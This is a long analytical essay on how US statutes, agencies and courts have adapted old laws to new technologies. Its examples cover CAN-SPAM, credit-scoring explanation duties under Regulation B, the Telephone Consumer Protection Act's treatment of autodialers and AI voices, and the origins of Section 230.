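A court can also change policy suddenly. In 2007, the Supreme Court rejected a pay discrimination claim by Lilly Ledbetter, a supervisor at a Goodyear tire plant. It held that the deadline for complaining to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission ran from each original decision about pay, even if that decision still affected later paychecks. The Commission had said that each unequal paycheck started a new deadline. A bill adopting that view got 56 votes in the Senate in April 2008, four short of what it needed. After the 2008 elections changed the Senate's membership, the bill passed there with 61 votes, and it became law in January 2009.

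Lawyers call such a statute an override. Congress can be quicker when nearly everyone dislikes the ruling. In 2003, it took two days to pass a bill answering a court decision against the Do Not Call registry. *Congressional Overrides of Supreme Court Statutory Interpretation Decisions, 1967–2011* (Christiansen and Eskridge, 2014) reports that Congress overrode 276 Supreme Court decisions in those 45 years, about six a year, according to the abstract on Election Law Blog. Overrides peaked in the 1990s and have fallen since 1999. Only a minority rebuked the Court for misreading Congress's original intention, according to another Election Law Blog post. The rest updated or clarified policy.

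*Victoria Nourse on Christiansen & Eskridge*, a review on Election Law Blog, notes that an agency was involved in 70 percent of the cases Congress overrode, and that Congress sided with the agency against the Court in three-quarters of those. So about half of all overrides adopted a view that an agency had held and the Court had rejected. An agency that loses in court may therefore still have its view enacted, although these figures don't show how often losing agencies fail to get such a statute.

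*The Influence of Congressional Preferences on Legislative Overrides of Supreme Court Decisions*, which covers 1946 to 1990, found that Congress was more likely to override a decision the further it lay from the views of pivotal legislators. The gridlock model predicts this pattern and also helps explain the later decline in overrides. The legal scholar Richard Hasen blames polarization, which widens the range of rulings that Congress can't agree to change. Christiansen and Eskridge accept that polarization is the likely cause but, according to SCOTUSblog, expected the decline to be brief because interest groups, agencies and states would press Congress to update aging statutes. Even with that pressure, a bill would still need 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster. Until overrides clearly recover, a forecast should treat a statutory response to an unpopular ruling as possible rather than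 likely.

### Why companies ask for a federal law

Companies usually oppose new duties, but they may support a moderate federal statute, or ask Congress for one, once states have started passing their own. A company selling nationwide has to comply with every state's version or follow the strictest one everywhere. A federal law that preempts the state laws removes that burden.

The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, the main federal law on commercial email, followed this pattern. Spam reached the agenda because its share of email was rising, not because of a disaster. The Act's findings put that share at more than half, up from an estimated 7 percent in 2001. Senators Conrad Burns, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, had been introducing spam bills since 2000, so a proposal was ready. More than 30 states had also passed their own laws. Congress found that these set different standards and that law-abiding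 businesses could hardly know which ones applied, because an email address doesn't reveal where its owner lives.

In September 2003, California increased the pressure for a federal law by forbidding marketers to send unsolicited commercial email to Californians who had not consented and had no existing relationship with the company. Recipients could sue for $1,000 per message, and the law was due to take effect on January 1, 2004. The Direct Marketing Association, the industry's trade group, had already shifted to supporting federal legislation. The Senate passed its bill 97 to 0 in October, and the House passed a version 392 to 5 in November. President George W. Bush signed the Act on December 16, and it took effect the day California's law would have.

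The federal rules were much easier on marketers. They could email people without consent as long as they identified the message as an advertisement, gave a postal address, stopped when a recipient opted out, and did not disguise the sender or use a misleading subject line. The FTC, other federal agencies, state attorneys general and internet providers could enforce the Act, but ordinary recipients could not sue under it. Companies accepted weaker rules nationwide in place of stricter ones in California, just as in the earlier example they would accept 40 everywhere instead of 80 in one state.

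The Act displaced state laws that specifically regulated commercial email, except to the extent that they prohibited falsehood or deception. It left in place state laws that were not specific to email, including contract, trespass and tort law. A preemption clause like this eliminates many technology-specific state statutes but leaves general state law open to reinterpretation.

Conditions for passing CAN-SPAM were unusually good because voters hated spam and the companies wanted a federal law. Its timing offers a more general lesson, which is that a federal statute becomes more likely when a large state's strict law is about to take effect. Companies have the same incentive in the fight over preempting state AI laws, but they can also ask Congress to remove the state duties without replacing them with federal ones.

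### How AI policy became partisan

A bill with support from both parties is much more likely to satisfy all the pivotal actors. Early state AI policy often had that support. Jacobson and colleagues surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022, and 65 percent preferred to start regulating AI immediately rather than wait, with no significant difference between the parties. The response rate was about 2 percent, and nobody from California or Texas took part, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The case studies are more useful because they show what happened when legislators voted.

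| State law | Main requirement | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Open records on tools that assess defendants | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019 | Notice and consent when AI reviews video interviews | Bipartisan |
| Illinois, 2021 | Some employers using AI must report applicants' race and ethnicity | Some Republicans opposed |
| Colorado, 2021 | Insurers must test for and report discrimination | Party-line vote |
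| Colorado, 2022 | A pause on new facial recognition purchases by police and schools | Republicans divided |

Jacobson and colleagues identify four things that can trigger a partisan fight: how supporters define the problem, what the bill requires, who speaks for and against it, and which existing policy area it becomes attached to. It was easier to reach agreement when the problem was defined as secrecy rather than racial bias, and when the bill required notice rather than stronger regulation. In the survey, 67 percent of Democrats preferred formal government regulation of AI to softer oversight, compared with 38 percent of Republicans.

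Witnesses also mattered. Ten insurance associations opposed civil rights and consumer groups over the 2021 Colorado bill, and the vote followed party lines. The 2022 facial recognition bill was stricter in some ways, but six academics supported it and the companies selling the technology had little organized help. Supporters also presented it as an issue for both schools and policing, a choice of policy area that Jacobson and colleagues call "subsystem shopping."

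These openings have narrowed since 2022. AI developers now coordinate their lobbying more, and vague worries have turned into specific disputes over bias and enforcement, on which the parties already had positions. Bipartisan votes for mild laws had partly hidden this disagreement, because some Democrats saw a notice requirement as a first step, while some Republicans may have seen it as a way to avoid anything stronger.

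Jacobson and colleagues studied only laws that passed, so they can't measure how much partisanship reduces the chance of passage. The effect should be larger in Congress than in many states. Colorado's insurance bill became law on Democratic votes alone, but a party-line bill in the US Senate normally falls short of the 60 votes it needs. However, Parinandi and colleagues (2024) found that one-party control did not seem to explain which states adopted AI laws. A forecast should at least distinguish mild statutes from strict ones, since a notice or transparency duty can attract votes that a ban or a duty to correct bias would lose.

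### Laws that need renewal

Delegating details to an agency helps a statute keep up with change, but the power can outlast the political agreement behind it. In *Delegation and Time*, Adler and Walker (2020) object that agencies use broad powers granted by one Congress to act, decades later, in ways that Congress never considered and the current one might not support. Congress can restrain an agency by attaching conditions to its budget, but this works better for stopping action than for updating the agency's powers.

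They propose that Congress return to reauthorizing regulatory statutes regularly, in some cases by giving them an expiration date. An expiration date changes the reversion point, much as in a spending bill. If a law at 45 continues by default, the three actors in the example can't agree to move it. If it will otherwise fall to 0, all three prefer a wide range of new versions to losing it, and they have to negotiate. Congress can also use the renewal bill to pass amendments about technologies it had not foreseen when it wrote the law.

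If negotiations over renewal fail, a law that most people want can expire. In July 2023, the House voted 409 to 1 to extend a federal program that protected chemical plants from terrorists. One senator objected to passing the extension without a full debate, and the program's authority expired that month. Adler and Walker accept that mandatory renewal will not be worthwhile in some fields.

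## Credit scoring and the broad duty to explain decisions

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which Congress expanded in 1976, govern most consumer credit decisions in the United States. Neither has an expiration date. Lenders began using machine learning decades later, and regulators have applied both laws to it without a new act of Congress. Some of the regulators' own additions have proved much easier to remove than the statutes.

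### From secret files to two statutes

Companies were collecting information about borrowers before computers existed. The Retail Credit Company, now Equifax, opened in Atlanta in 1899. By the 1960s its investigators were asking neighbors about people's drinking, marriages and reputations, and the company sold the results to insurers, employers and lenders. People generally could not see their own files, so someone could lose a loan or a job because of a mistake and never learn why.

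Existing law gave little help to people who were the subject of credit reports. If a credit bureau had reported to a customer with a legitimate interest, most state courts required a defamation plaintiff to prove malice. Privacy claims usually required wide publicity, and a confidential report had very few readers. Judges could have relaxed either rule, but they could hardly have set up a national procedure for inspecting and correcting files.

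A House subcommittee held hearings on credit bureaus in March 1968, and President Nixon signed the Fair Credit Reporting Act 31 months later, in October 1970. The Act let people learn what was in their files and dispute it. A lender that refused someone because of a credit report had to name the bureau that supplied it, but did not have to give the reason for the refusal. The Act also shielded the bureaus from many defamation, privacy and negligence suits.

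Statistical scoring was spreading in the same years. In 1941 the economist David Durand had used records of good and bad loans to predict repayment, and Fair, Isaac, a company founded in 1956, sold its first scoring system in 1958. A lender using a scorecard gives an applicant points for facts such as years in the same job, adds them up and compares the total with a passing mark. Scoring appealed to lenders who received too many credit card applications for loan officers to study one by one.

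The second statute arose from complaints about discrimination by both loan officers and scorecards. In May 1972, the National Commission on Consumer Finance, which Congress had created, heard that lenders ignored wives' earnings and made women reapply for credit when they married. No federal law generally prohibited this. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, signed in October 1974, 29 months after those hearings, banned credit discrimination based on sex or marital status. In March 1976, Congress extended the ban to race, color, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance, and required lenders to give reasons when they turned people down.

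Both original statutes therefore came within three years of public hearings, although the practices were decades old. The lag is far longer if a forecaster measures it from when the harm first occurs rather than from when officials begin to investigate. The shorter lag is more useful, but it comes from hearings that led to statutes, and many hearings don't. Being part of a larger banking bill also helped each act pass Congress.

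### What happens when a lender refuses

The duty to give reasons arises when a lender takes an "adverse action." Refusing an application qualifies, and closing an account, worsening its terms or declining to raise a credit limit can too. The lender normally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant. It must either state its reasons or tell the applicant how to request them.

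Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the reasons a lender gives for rejecting an application must be specific, and they must be the principal ones. The Federal Reserve Board wrote the rule, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took it over in 2011. Telling applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) explains that a lender using a scoring system must disclose the factors the system actually scored and may not leave out any that was a principal reason. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the notice must say so, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. The lender need not explain why old cars count against applicants.

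Congress required these notices because having to explain a decision would discourage lenders from discriminating, and knowing the reason would help applicants correct a mistake or improve their finances. The Senate committee called the requirement "a strong and necessary adjunct to the antidiscrimination purpose of the legislation." The duty applies only to credit, but it is general in that neither its purposes nor its wording depends on how the lender reached its decision.

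### How Regulation B made room for scoring

Congress knew about credit scoring in 1976. The amended Act let lenders consider age in an "empirically derived" credit system if the system was statistically sound, and it left the standard to the Board, which set it in 1977. Under Regulation B, a qualifying system must be based on data about creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants, serve the lender's legitimate business interests, follow accepted statistical methods, and be checked periodically to confirm that it still predicts repayment. The system may not count age against an applicant who is 62 or older. Any other method is a "judgmental system." Lenders may use one, but they face tighter limits on how they consider age.

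This definition describes what a system must achieve and doesn't mention scorecards, computers or any particular formula. A lender could therefore replace a paper scorecard with logistic regression, and later with a machine-learning model, without Congress having to amend the law. Callander and Krehbiel's argument for delegation fits this history well, because legislators settled the principle and an agency wrote a standard that could cover new methods.

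### Why disclosure of the score took two more statutes

The notice gives an applicant reasons, but the 1976 amendments did not entitle anyone to the score itself. That mattered more after 1989, when Fair, Isaac introduced a general-purpose score that many lenders could buy through the credit bureaus. Regulators could not reinterpret existing law to require disclosure of the scores. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act applies to creditors, not to the bureaus that supply scores, and in 1996 Congress amended the Fair Credit Reporting Act to say explicitly that bureaus did not have to include scores when disclosing a consumer's file.

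California passed a score-disclosure law in 2000. Congress followed in December 2003 with the Fair and Accurate Credit Transactions Act, which let consumers buy their scores from the bureaus and required mortgage lenders to give scores to applicants. Consumers gained these rights partly because lenders needed a bill to keep provisions that preempted state credit-reporting laws from expiring on January 1, 2004. The act made those provisions permanent.

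The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed after the financial crisis, extended score disclosure to people who were refused a credit card or a car loan. A lender that relies on a credit score to refuse someone must now disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it, generally up to four, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them. The rule also covers landlords, insurers and employers if they use such a score. Counting from 1989, the two disclosure duties took 14 and 21 years to enact, much longer than either original statute took after its hearings.

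### A refusal by a machine-learning model

Suppose a lender's model starts every applicant at 500 points, adjusts the score for four factors and approves anyone who reaches 600. A self-employed musician scores 564 and is denied. The official commentary on Regulation B accepts several ways of selecting the reasons the lender gives for the denial. One is to compare the applicant's score on each factor with the scores of people who only just passed.

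| Factor | Average for people who just passed | Musician | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | +20 | −12 | −32 |
| Share of card limits in use | +30 | +14 | −16 |
| Length of credit history | +25 | +33 | +8 |
| Income relative to payments | +25 | +29 | +4 |
| **Total score** | **600** | **564** | **−36** |

The notice should give the musician's occupation as a reason, along with the share of card limits in use. It should not mention income, which helped the application. CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024) discusses a very similar case. According to the circular, if an algorithm rejects someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not satisfy the law, even if the lender treats profession as a clue to future earnings. The CFPB's sample forms list common reasons, but if the real reason is missing, the lender must write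 it in instead of ticking the nearest box.

A scorecard produces a table like this automatically. A machine-learning model may combine hundreds of variables whose effects can't simply be added together, so the lender has to estimate how much each contributed, often with separate explanation software. According to the 2022 circular, some lenders use such software, but its output only approximates the model. The lender must be able to check that the approximation is accurate, which may be impossible for the most opaque models.

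### The circulars and their withdrawal

In the first circular, issued in May 2022, the CFPB said that a lender must give specific reasons for a refusal even when its algorithm is too complex to supply them. The CFPB also said that the law does "not permit creditors to use complex algorithms" if they cannot then give accurate reasons. Congress never voted to restrict opaque models in lending, but the duty to send a letter explaining every refusal has that effect, because a lender cannot safely use a model it is unable to explain.

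The second circular, released in September 2023, dealt with vague reasons. If a lender cuts someone's credit limit because of where they shop, "purchasing history" is probably too general a reason, and the lender would likely have to name the type of store or goods. The FTC had already sued the card company CompuCredit for deception in 2008, alleging among other things that it cut credit lines because customers used their cards at places such as pawn shops and night clubs.

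The CFPB had sounded less strict in a 2020 blog post, which stressed that the existing rules had "built-in flexibility" for AI. Goodwin's *CFPB Says Creditors Must Provide Reasons For Taking Adverse Action* (2022) contrasts that post with the circular and notes that the CFPB later attached a disclaimer calling the post incomplete. The statute had not changed between the post and the circular, although there was a new president.

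The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, counted 67 withdrawn documents in all (NCLC, 2025). Mondaq's *CFPB withdraws dozens of guidance documents as part of deregulatory push* summarizes the CFPB's reasons as reducing compliance burdens, avoiding overlap with other agencies and removing guidance that went beyond the law.

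The musician is still entitled to the same notice, because the circulars by their own terms imposed no legal requirements, and the passages they relied on in the Act and Regulation B remain in force. Lawyers can still cite the withdrawn reasoning, though a judge may give it little weight. Lenders lost a clear warning about how the CFPB would treat a vague notice, and applicants lost some prospect that it would act on one. Because guidance alone does not count as reinterpretation in a forecast, neither issuing the circulars nor withdrawing them should change how anyone scores this harm. The 1977 regulation and the suit against CompuCredit are better evidence that existing law reached new methods of lending.

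### The end of the effects test

An accurate notice can show that a model penalized musicians, but not whether the penalty falls mostly on one racial group. Until 2026, Regulation B addressed that problem through the "effects test," which lawyers usually call disparate impact. A neutral-looking practice could break the law if it fell disproportionately on a protected group, even if the lender meant no harm. The lender could defend the practice by showing a legitimate business need that it could not reasonably meet in a less harmful way. The test suits machine learning because a model can use a stand-in for race that no employee chose.

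CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on April 22, deleted the test and states that the Act does not recognize it. A lender still may not deliberately use a neutral factor as a proxy for race, but whoever challenges the lender now has to prove that intent. The agency adopted the rule as proposed, although most of the roughly 64,500 comments it received were opposed.

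The dispute is about a weakness that the effects test has had since 1977. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under employment and housing laws whose text refers to the consequences of an action, such as a clause against making a home "unavailable" because of race. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act only forbids lenders to "discriminate" on the basis of certain traits. When the Board adopted the effects test, it cited committee reports, which Congress did not vote on, including a Senate report saying that courts and agencies were "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices."

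Opponents of the change answered that the Supreme Court had used "on the basis of" when it first recognized disparate impact in employment. They also noted that the Act requires courts to consider whether a violation was intentional when they set punitive damages, which implies that a violation can be unintentional. One commenter added that Congress had rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 to limit the Act to intentional discrimination. These arguments have merit, and one federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, has held that the Act allows disparate impact claims. But the Supreme Court has never decided the question, and the CFPB's reading of the text alone is at least as natural as its opponents'.

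Removing the 49-year-old test took just over eight months, from the proposal in November 2025 to the effective date of July 21, 2026. WRE News' *National Fair Housing Alliance Sues CFPB* quotes the president of the alliance, which sued in May, complaining that "The statute did not change." No vote in Congress was needed for that same reason. An agency can withdraw guidance with a published notice. It can undo a regulation by repeating the rulemaking process, though it then has to defend the result in court. It cannot repeal the duty to give reasons, because that duty is in the Act, and the 2026 rule left the notice provisions alone, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*.

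A forecaster who sees an agency extend an old law should therefore check whether the statute states the duty outright or the agency inferred it from a committee report. A new administration can neglect a duty stated in the statute, as with the notices, but can't abolish it. An inferred duty is less secure because a new administration can drop the inference and a judge can reject it.

Courts may still restore the effects test. The fair housing group did not ask for a preliminary injunction, and the last brief in its case is due on January 12, 2027, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). The publication expects the dispute to reach the Supreme Court, where it thinks the conservative majority may well side with the CFPB. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts group filed a second suit on October 29 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).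 The Act protects lenders that follow an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down, so the change can affect lending before any judge approves it. If the Supreme Court adopts the CFPB's reading, only Congress could bring the test back, as with EPA's endangerment finding.

Borrowers can still bring disparate-impact claims over mortgages under the Fair Housing Act, and over other loans in some states. Federal enforcement has shrunk further, as the FTC stopped pursuing disparate-impact claims in August 2026 (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). Maryland, by contrast, wrote protection against discriminatory effects into its housing law in May, and New Jersey adopted a disparate-impact rule. The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's rule, arguing that it pushes lenders toward race-conscious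 decisions that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

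## Telemarketing and a statute tied to particular equipment

Lenders must explain a credit refusal however they reached the decision. The coverage of the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 depends much more on the equipment used. One of its phrases came to cover much less as calling technology changed, while another turned out to cover AI voices 32 years later.

### What Congress banned in 1991

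According to Congress's findings in the *Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991*, more than 300,000 solicitors called over 18 million Americans every day, and sales by telephone had more than quadrupled since 1984, to $435 billion. Over half the states had restricted such calls, but telemarketers could evade those laws by calling from another state. Weak state laws therefore created the pressure for a federal law, whereas the pressure for CAN-SPAM came largely from strict ones.

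Under the Act, a caller generally needs the recipient's "prior express consent" to call a home using an "artificial or prerecorded voice." Calls to cell phones, hospital rooms and emergency lines need consent if the caller uses such a voice or an "automatic telephone dialing system," usually called an autodialer. The Act also banned unsolicited advertising by fax.

Congress defined an autodialer as equipment that can "store or produce" phone numbers using "a random or sequential number generator" and then dial them. Such a machine might call 555-0101, then 555-0102, and so on through the exchange, regardless of whose numbers they were. Congress did not define "artificial" or "prerecorded voice."

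Anyone who receives an illegal robocall can sue for their actual loss or $500 per violation, whichever is greater, and a judge can triple the $500 if the caller broke the law knowingly. A class action over 10,000 illegal calls could cost a company $5 million, or $15 million if it knew it was breaking the law. These sums give lawyers a strong incentive to test the Act's wording against each new way of reaching people by phone.

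Congress was less decisive about sales calls from live people. It told the FCC to find a way for people to refuse these calls and allowed, but did not require, the agency to set up a national database of the phone numbers of people who objected. Welborn (2004), in *Regulation of the Telemarketing Industry*, recounts that the FCC instead made each company keep its own list of people who had asked it to stop calling.

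In 1994 Congress passed a second statute, the Telemarketing and Consumer Fraud and Abuse Prevention Act, which applies whatever equipment the caller uses. It directed the FTC to write rules against "deceptive" and "other abusive" telemarketing. The resulting Telemarketing Sales Rule also relied at first on do-not-call lists kept by each company, which telemarketers often ignored, according to the FTC's *The Status of the National Do Not Call Registry* (2003). In December 2002 the FTC amended the rule to create a single national list, reasoning that calling anyone on it was abusive.

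### Six days in September 2003

The Do Not Call Registry opened on June 27, 2003. People registered more than 10 million phone numbers within three days and more than 50 million by late September. Telemarketers had to stop calling those numbers on October 1, but their trade associations had already sued in Oklahoma City and Denver.

On September 23, 2003, Judge Lee West in Oklahoma City ruled that the FTC had no authority to create the registry. Congress had expressly given the FCC power to set up a national list, and the 1994 act did not mention one. Congress had passed laws earlier that year to fund the FTC's registry, but West held that these merely recognized what the agency had done.

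On Wednesday the FTC appealed, and members of Congress introduced at least four bills to give it the missing authority. On Thursday the House passed one of them 412 to 8, and the Senate passed it 95 to 0. The same day, Judge Edward Nottingham in Denver ruled that the registry violated the First Amendment because it blocked calls from businesses but not from charities. An ordinary statute can't overrule a constitutional decision, so the new bill didn't resolve the First Amendment problem.

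President Bush signed the bill on Monday, September 29. The FCC had adopted a matching rule in June, which neither judge had struck down, and its chairman announced that the agency would enforce that rule from October 1. In February 2004 a federal appeals court reversed the Denver decision. According to Welborn, the court also found that the broad wording of the 1994 act had given the FTC enough authority even before Congress acted.

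Congress could move this fast because it had already approved the policy. It had passed the funding laws in February, and the new bill only had to confirm the FTC's power, so there was almost nothing to negotiate. Legislators also knew that tens of millions of people expected the calls to stop the following Wednesday. "Twenty-four hours ago we found out about the problem," Representative Charlie Bass said, according to Boston University's *House Rescues National Do-Not-Call at Last Minute*. Bass had co-sponsored both the new bill and the earlier one that West found inadequate.

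Few court rulings meet these conditions. The Ledbetter pay bill, for example, had majority support in the Senate but couldn't get past a filibuster until after an election. A new AI harm is even less likely to meet them, because Congress usually has no existing policy to restore. The 11 years between Congress allowing a national do-not-call list and the FTC announcing one are a better guide to how long a new protection takes. By early 2004, 36 states had passed laws creating their own lists.

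### The autodialer definition

By the 2010s, companies often used stored lists of numbers to contact people automatically. Noah Duguid kept getting texts from Facebook warning that someone had tried to log in to an account linked to his number. Duguid had never had a Facebook account and could not get the texts to stop, so he sued, arguing that Facebook had used an autodialer.

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Facebook, Inc. v. Duguid* (2021) depended on a point of grammar. Facebook's system stored numbers and texted them automatically, but it did not use a random or sequential number generator. Duguid argued, and the Ninth Circuit agreed, that the statute's words about a generator applied only to equipment that "produces" numbers, so equipment that "stores" and dials them was also covered.

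All nine justices ruled for Facebook. Justice Sonia Sotomayor's opinion held that a phrase at the end of a short list normally applies to everything in the list, so an autodialer must use a number generator whether it stores numbers or produces them. That reading also fit the dangers that worried Congress in 1991, since random dialing could reach emergency lines and sequential dialing could tie up every line at a business. On Duguid's reading, nearly every modern cell phone would be an autodialer, and its owner could owe damages for an automatic text reply. Sotomayor wrote that Congress had meant to use "a scalpel" on these problems, and SCOTUSblog quotes her warning that Duguid's reading would take "a chainsaw" to them.

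Duguid also objected that number generators were a "senescent technology," one likely to become outdated soon. The Court answered that even if so, it could not rewrite the Act for modern technology. After the ruling, a company could send automatic texts to a stored list of customers without triggering the autodialer ban. The ruling did not affect the ban on artificial and prerecorded voices.

### The "artificial voice" ban and AI

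The FCC began asking how the Act applied to AI in November 2023, and on January 16, 2024, the 26 attorneys general urged it to cover AI voices. After that, voters in New Hampshire got a call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them to skip the state's primary and "save your vote." The FCC sent a cease-and-desist letter to a company that had originated the calls, according to a law firm's client alert, Cooley's *FCC* (2024). The agency adopted its ruling on February 2 and released it six days later. The fake Biden call was a focusing event that may have led the agency to act sooner, but the legal argument was ready before the call.

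The FCC reasoned that a cloned voice is "artificial" because no person is speaking, whether the voice belongs to a real person or an invented one. The agency also refused to exempt AI said to be as good as a live agent. It had already ruled in 2020 that the Act still covers a call when a human picks which recorded clips to play. Callers using AI voices must also say at the start who is responsible for the call and, if they are selling something, offer a way to opt out.

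The autodialer definition and the artificial-voice ban come from the same statute, but the definition has come to cover less while the ban has come to cover more. The definition specifies how a machine works inside, so engineers can avoid it by building the machine differently. The ban applies to what comes out of the phone, so it still covers an artificial voice produced by a new method. Calling the whole Act technology-specific hides this difference, so a forecaster needs to look at the particular words that would have to cover the new harm.

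However, the autodialer phrase faced more opposition than the artificial voice phrase. Facebook fought the autodialer claim to the Supreme Court, while nobody who commented on the FCC's inquiry opposed its conclusion about AI voices, and a telecommunications trade group asked for it. The FCC also cited a 2023 opinion in which the Ninth Circuit described an artificial voice as including one "originated by artificial intelligence," but that case was about text messages, so the court did not have to decide the point. The FCC's reading is probably right, though a well-funded defendant has more reason to contest it than anyone had in 2024.

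The ruling also does not address the deception of voters in New Hampshire. The Act made the call illegal because the recipients had not agreed to hear an artificial voice, so a human impersonator calling each voter live would not have broken this part of the Act.

### How firmly the FCC's readings bind courts

Until 2025, a defendant in a robocall suit often had little chance to dispute the FCC's reading of the Act. Under a federal law called the Hobbs Act, direct challenges to many FCC orders go to the appeals courts and must be filed soon after the order. Many trial judges concluded that after this deadline they had to follow the FCC, even in a suit between private parties.

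*McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* ended that practice. McKesson had sent unsolicited fax advertisements to medical practices in 2009 and 2010, and one recipient sued. During the case, the FCC decided that the fax ban did not cover faxes received through an online service, which threatened a large part of the claim. The Supreme Court held 6–3 that trial judges in enforcement suits must interpret the statute for themselves, giving the agency's view "appropriate respect," according to SCOTUSblog's *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corporation* (2025).

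The Regulatory Review's *Lessons for Deference From the Telephone Consumer Protection Act* (2025) treats *McLaughlin* as an expansion of *Loper Bright*. In practice, a party can now dispute an FCC reading years after the deadline for a direct challenge. Either side may benefit. The plaintiff in *McLaughlin* wanted to avoid the FCC's reading, but defendants have won several of the important rulings since.

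In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, decided *Bradford v. Sovereign Pest Control*. A 2012 FCC rule required written consent for prerecorded or autodialed marketing calls to cell phones. The court held that the Act requires only "express consent," which a person can give orally (Holland & Knight, 2026). The FCC's AI ruling had repeated the requirement for written consent, so companies in those states that sell with AI voices now have a good argument that oral consent is enough, though they still need consent.

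Other courts have narrowed when a call counts as "using" an artificial or prerecorded voice. In January 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that a Republican National Committee text with a video attached was a "call," but that the video's recorded voice did not trigger the voice ban because the recipient had to press play, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Ninth Circuit Holds That Texts Are Calls Under the TCPA* (2026). By the same logic, a campaign could text a video of a cloned voice without breaking that part of the Act. Commissioner Starks had said the FCC's authority covered voice cloning in both calls and texts.

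Burr & Forman's *Illinois District Court Holds Introduction of Prerecorded Message During Call* describes a similar limit. The judge read "make any call using" an artificial or prerecorded voice to refer to how the call begins, and dismissed a claim about a recording played partway through a live conversation. If other courts agree, a company might avoid the ban by having a person start each call and then hand it to an AI agent. This would cost more than letting the AI dial, but much less than having people do all the talking.

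Trial courts also disagree about whether people on the Do Not Call Registry can sue over texts. A Georgia judge ruled in February 2026 that they can't, because the relevant part of the Act refers to a "telephone call." Hogan Lovells' *District Courts Increasingly Divided on Whether the TCPA Allows Do-Not-Call Claims* attributes the growing number of such rulings to *Loper Bright* and *McLaughlin*.

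None of these decisions rejects the FCC's view that an AI voice is "artificial," but they show that a court can accept an agency's reading of one word and still narrow the law by how it reads the words around it. The forecast that AI robocalls will remain illegal without consent is fairly safe. Forecasts about AI voices in texts, videos or mixed calls are much less safe.

### The bills that have not passed

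Congress has left AI robocalls to the 1991 Act. The Do Not Disturb Act, which was pending when the FCC issued its ruling, would have doubled the penalty for using AI to impersonate someone on a call with intent to defraud. Another pending bill, from a bipartisan group of senators, would have banned AI content that falsely depicts federal candidates in order to influence an election. Both died when that Congress ended in January 2025, as did the QUIET Act, which would require robocallers to disclose their use of AI. Its sponsor reintroduced it in 2025, but it has not become law.

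The FCC has also moved slowly. It has apparently not finalized the rules on AI-generated calls that it proposed in September 2024, and its July 2026 robocall proposal would tighten a database that phone companies must join to carry calls (FCC, 2026). Sponsors of the AI bills have a harder case to make than those of the TAKE IT DOWN Act did, because they are asking Congress to add disclosures and penalties to an existing ban.

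## Social media and the immunity that blocked existing law

The 1991 telephone law let people who received illegal robocalls sue. In 1996 Congress did roughly the opposite for the internet by passing Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which stopped people from using much of tort law against online platforms. For about two decades, someone hurt through a website could rarely get a judge to consider whether the company had been careless. That began to change in 2021, and in 2026 lawsuits against platforms produced two jury verdicts and a settlement worth up to $17 billion. Congress has been considering a new statute on the same harms since 2022 but has not passed one.

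### From Prodigy to Section 230

In October 1994, an anonymous user of Prodigy, an early online service, wrote on its "Money Talk" bulletin board that the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont had committed fraud in a share offering. The firm sued Prodigy for defamation. The law holds a newspaper responsible for a letter it prints, but holds a bookstore responsible only if it knew or should have known that a book it sold was defamatory. In 1991 a federal judge had treated CompuServe, a service that did not review posts, like a bookstore. In May 1995 a New York trial judge treated Prodigy like a newspaper, because it had content guidelines, screened posts for offensive words and let volunteers delete messages.

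The two rulings together gave companies a reason to leave everything up, because removing some bad posts could make them liable for the ones they missed. Representatives Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden wrote a provision to reverse the Prodigy decision, and the House adopted it 420 to 4 that August. It became law in February 1996, nine months after the ruling, as a small part of a much larger telecommunications act. Hardly anyone had a reason to oppose it, because online services were a young industry and the main losers were people the services had not yet harmed.

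Section 230 bars anyone from treating a platform as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. It separately protects platforms that remove objectionable material in good faith. The person who wrote a post can still be liable for it, as can a platform that helped create it. Federal criminal law and intellectual property law still apply. The section preempts inconsistent state claims, so it can block claims under general tort law, which CAN-SPAM did not preempt.

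Congress did not say whether a platform could still be liable as a distributor, like the bookstore, once someone had told it about a harmful post. That question arose in Kenneth Zeran's case. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, an anonymous America Online user advertised T-shirts joking about the attack and told buyers to call Zeran, who had nothing to do with the shirts. At one point he received an abusive call about every two minutes. America Online deleted the first advertisement, but more appeared. In 1997, the Fourth Circuit held that a distributor is one kind of publisher, so Section 230 protected the company even after Zeran complained. The judges worried that platforms would otherwise delete whatever anybody objected to.

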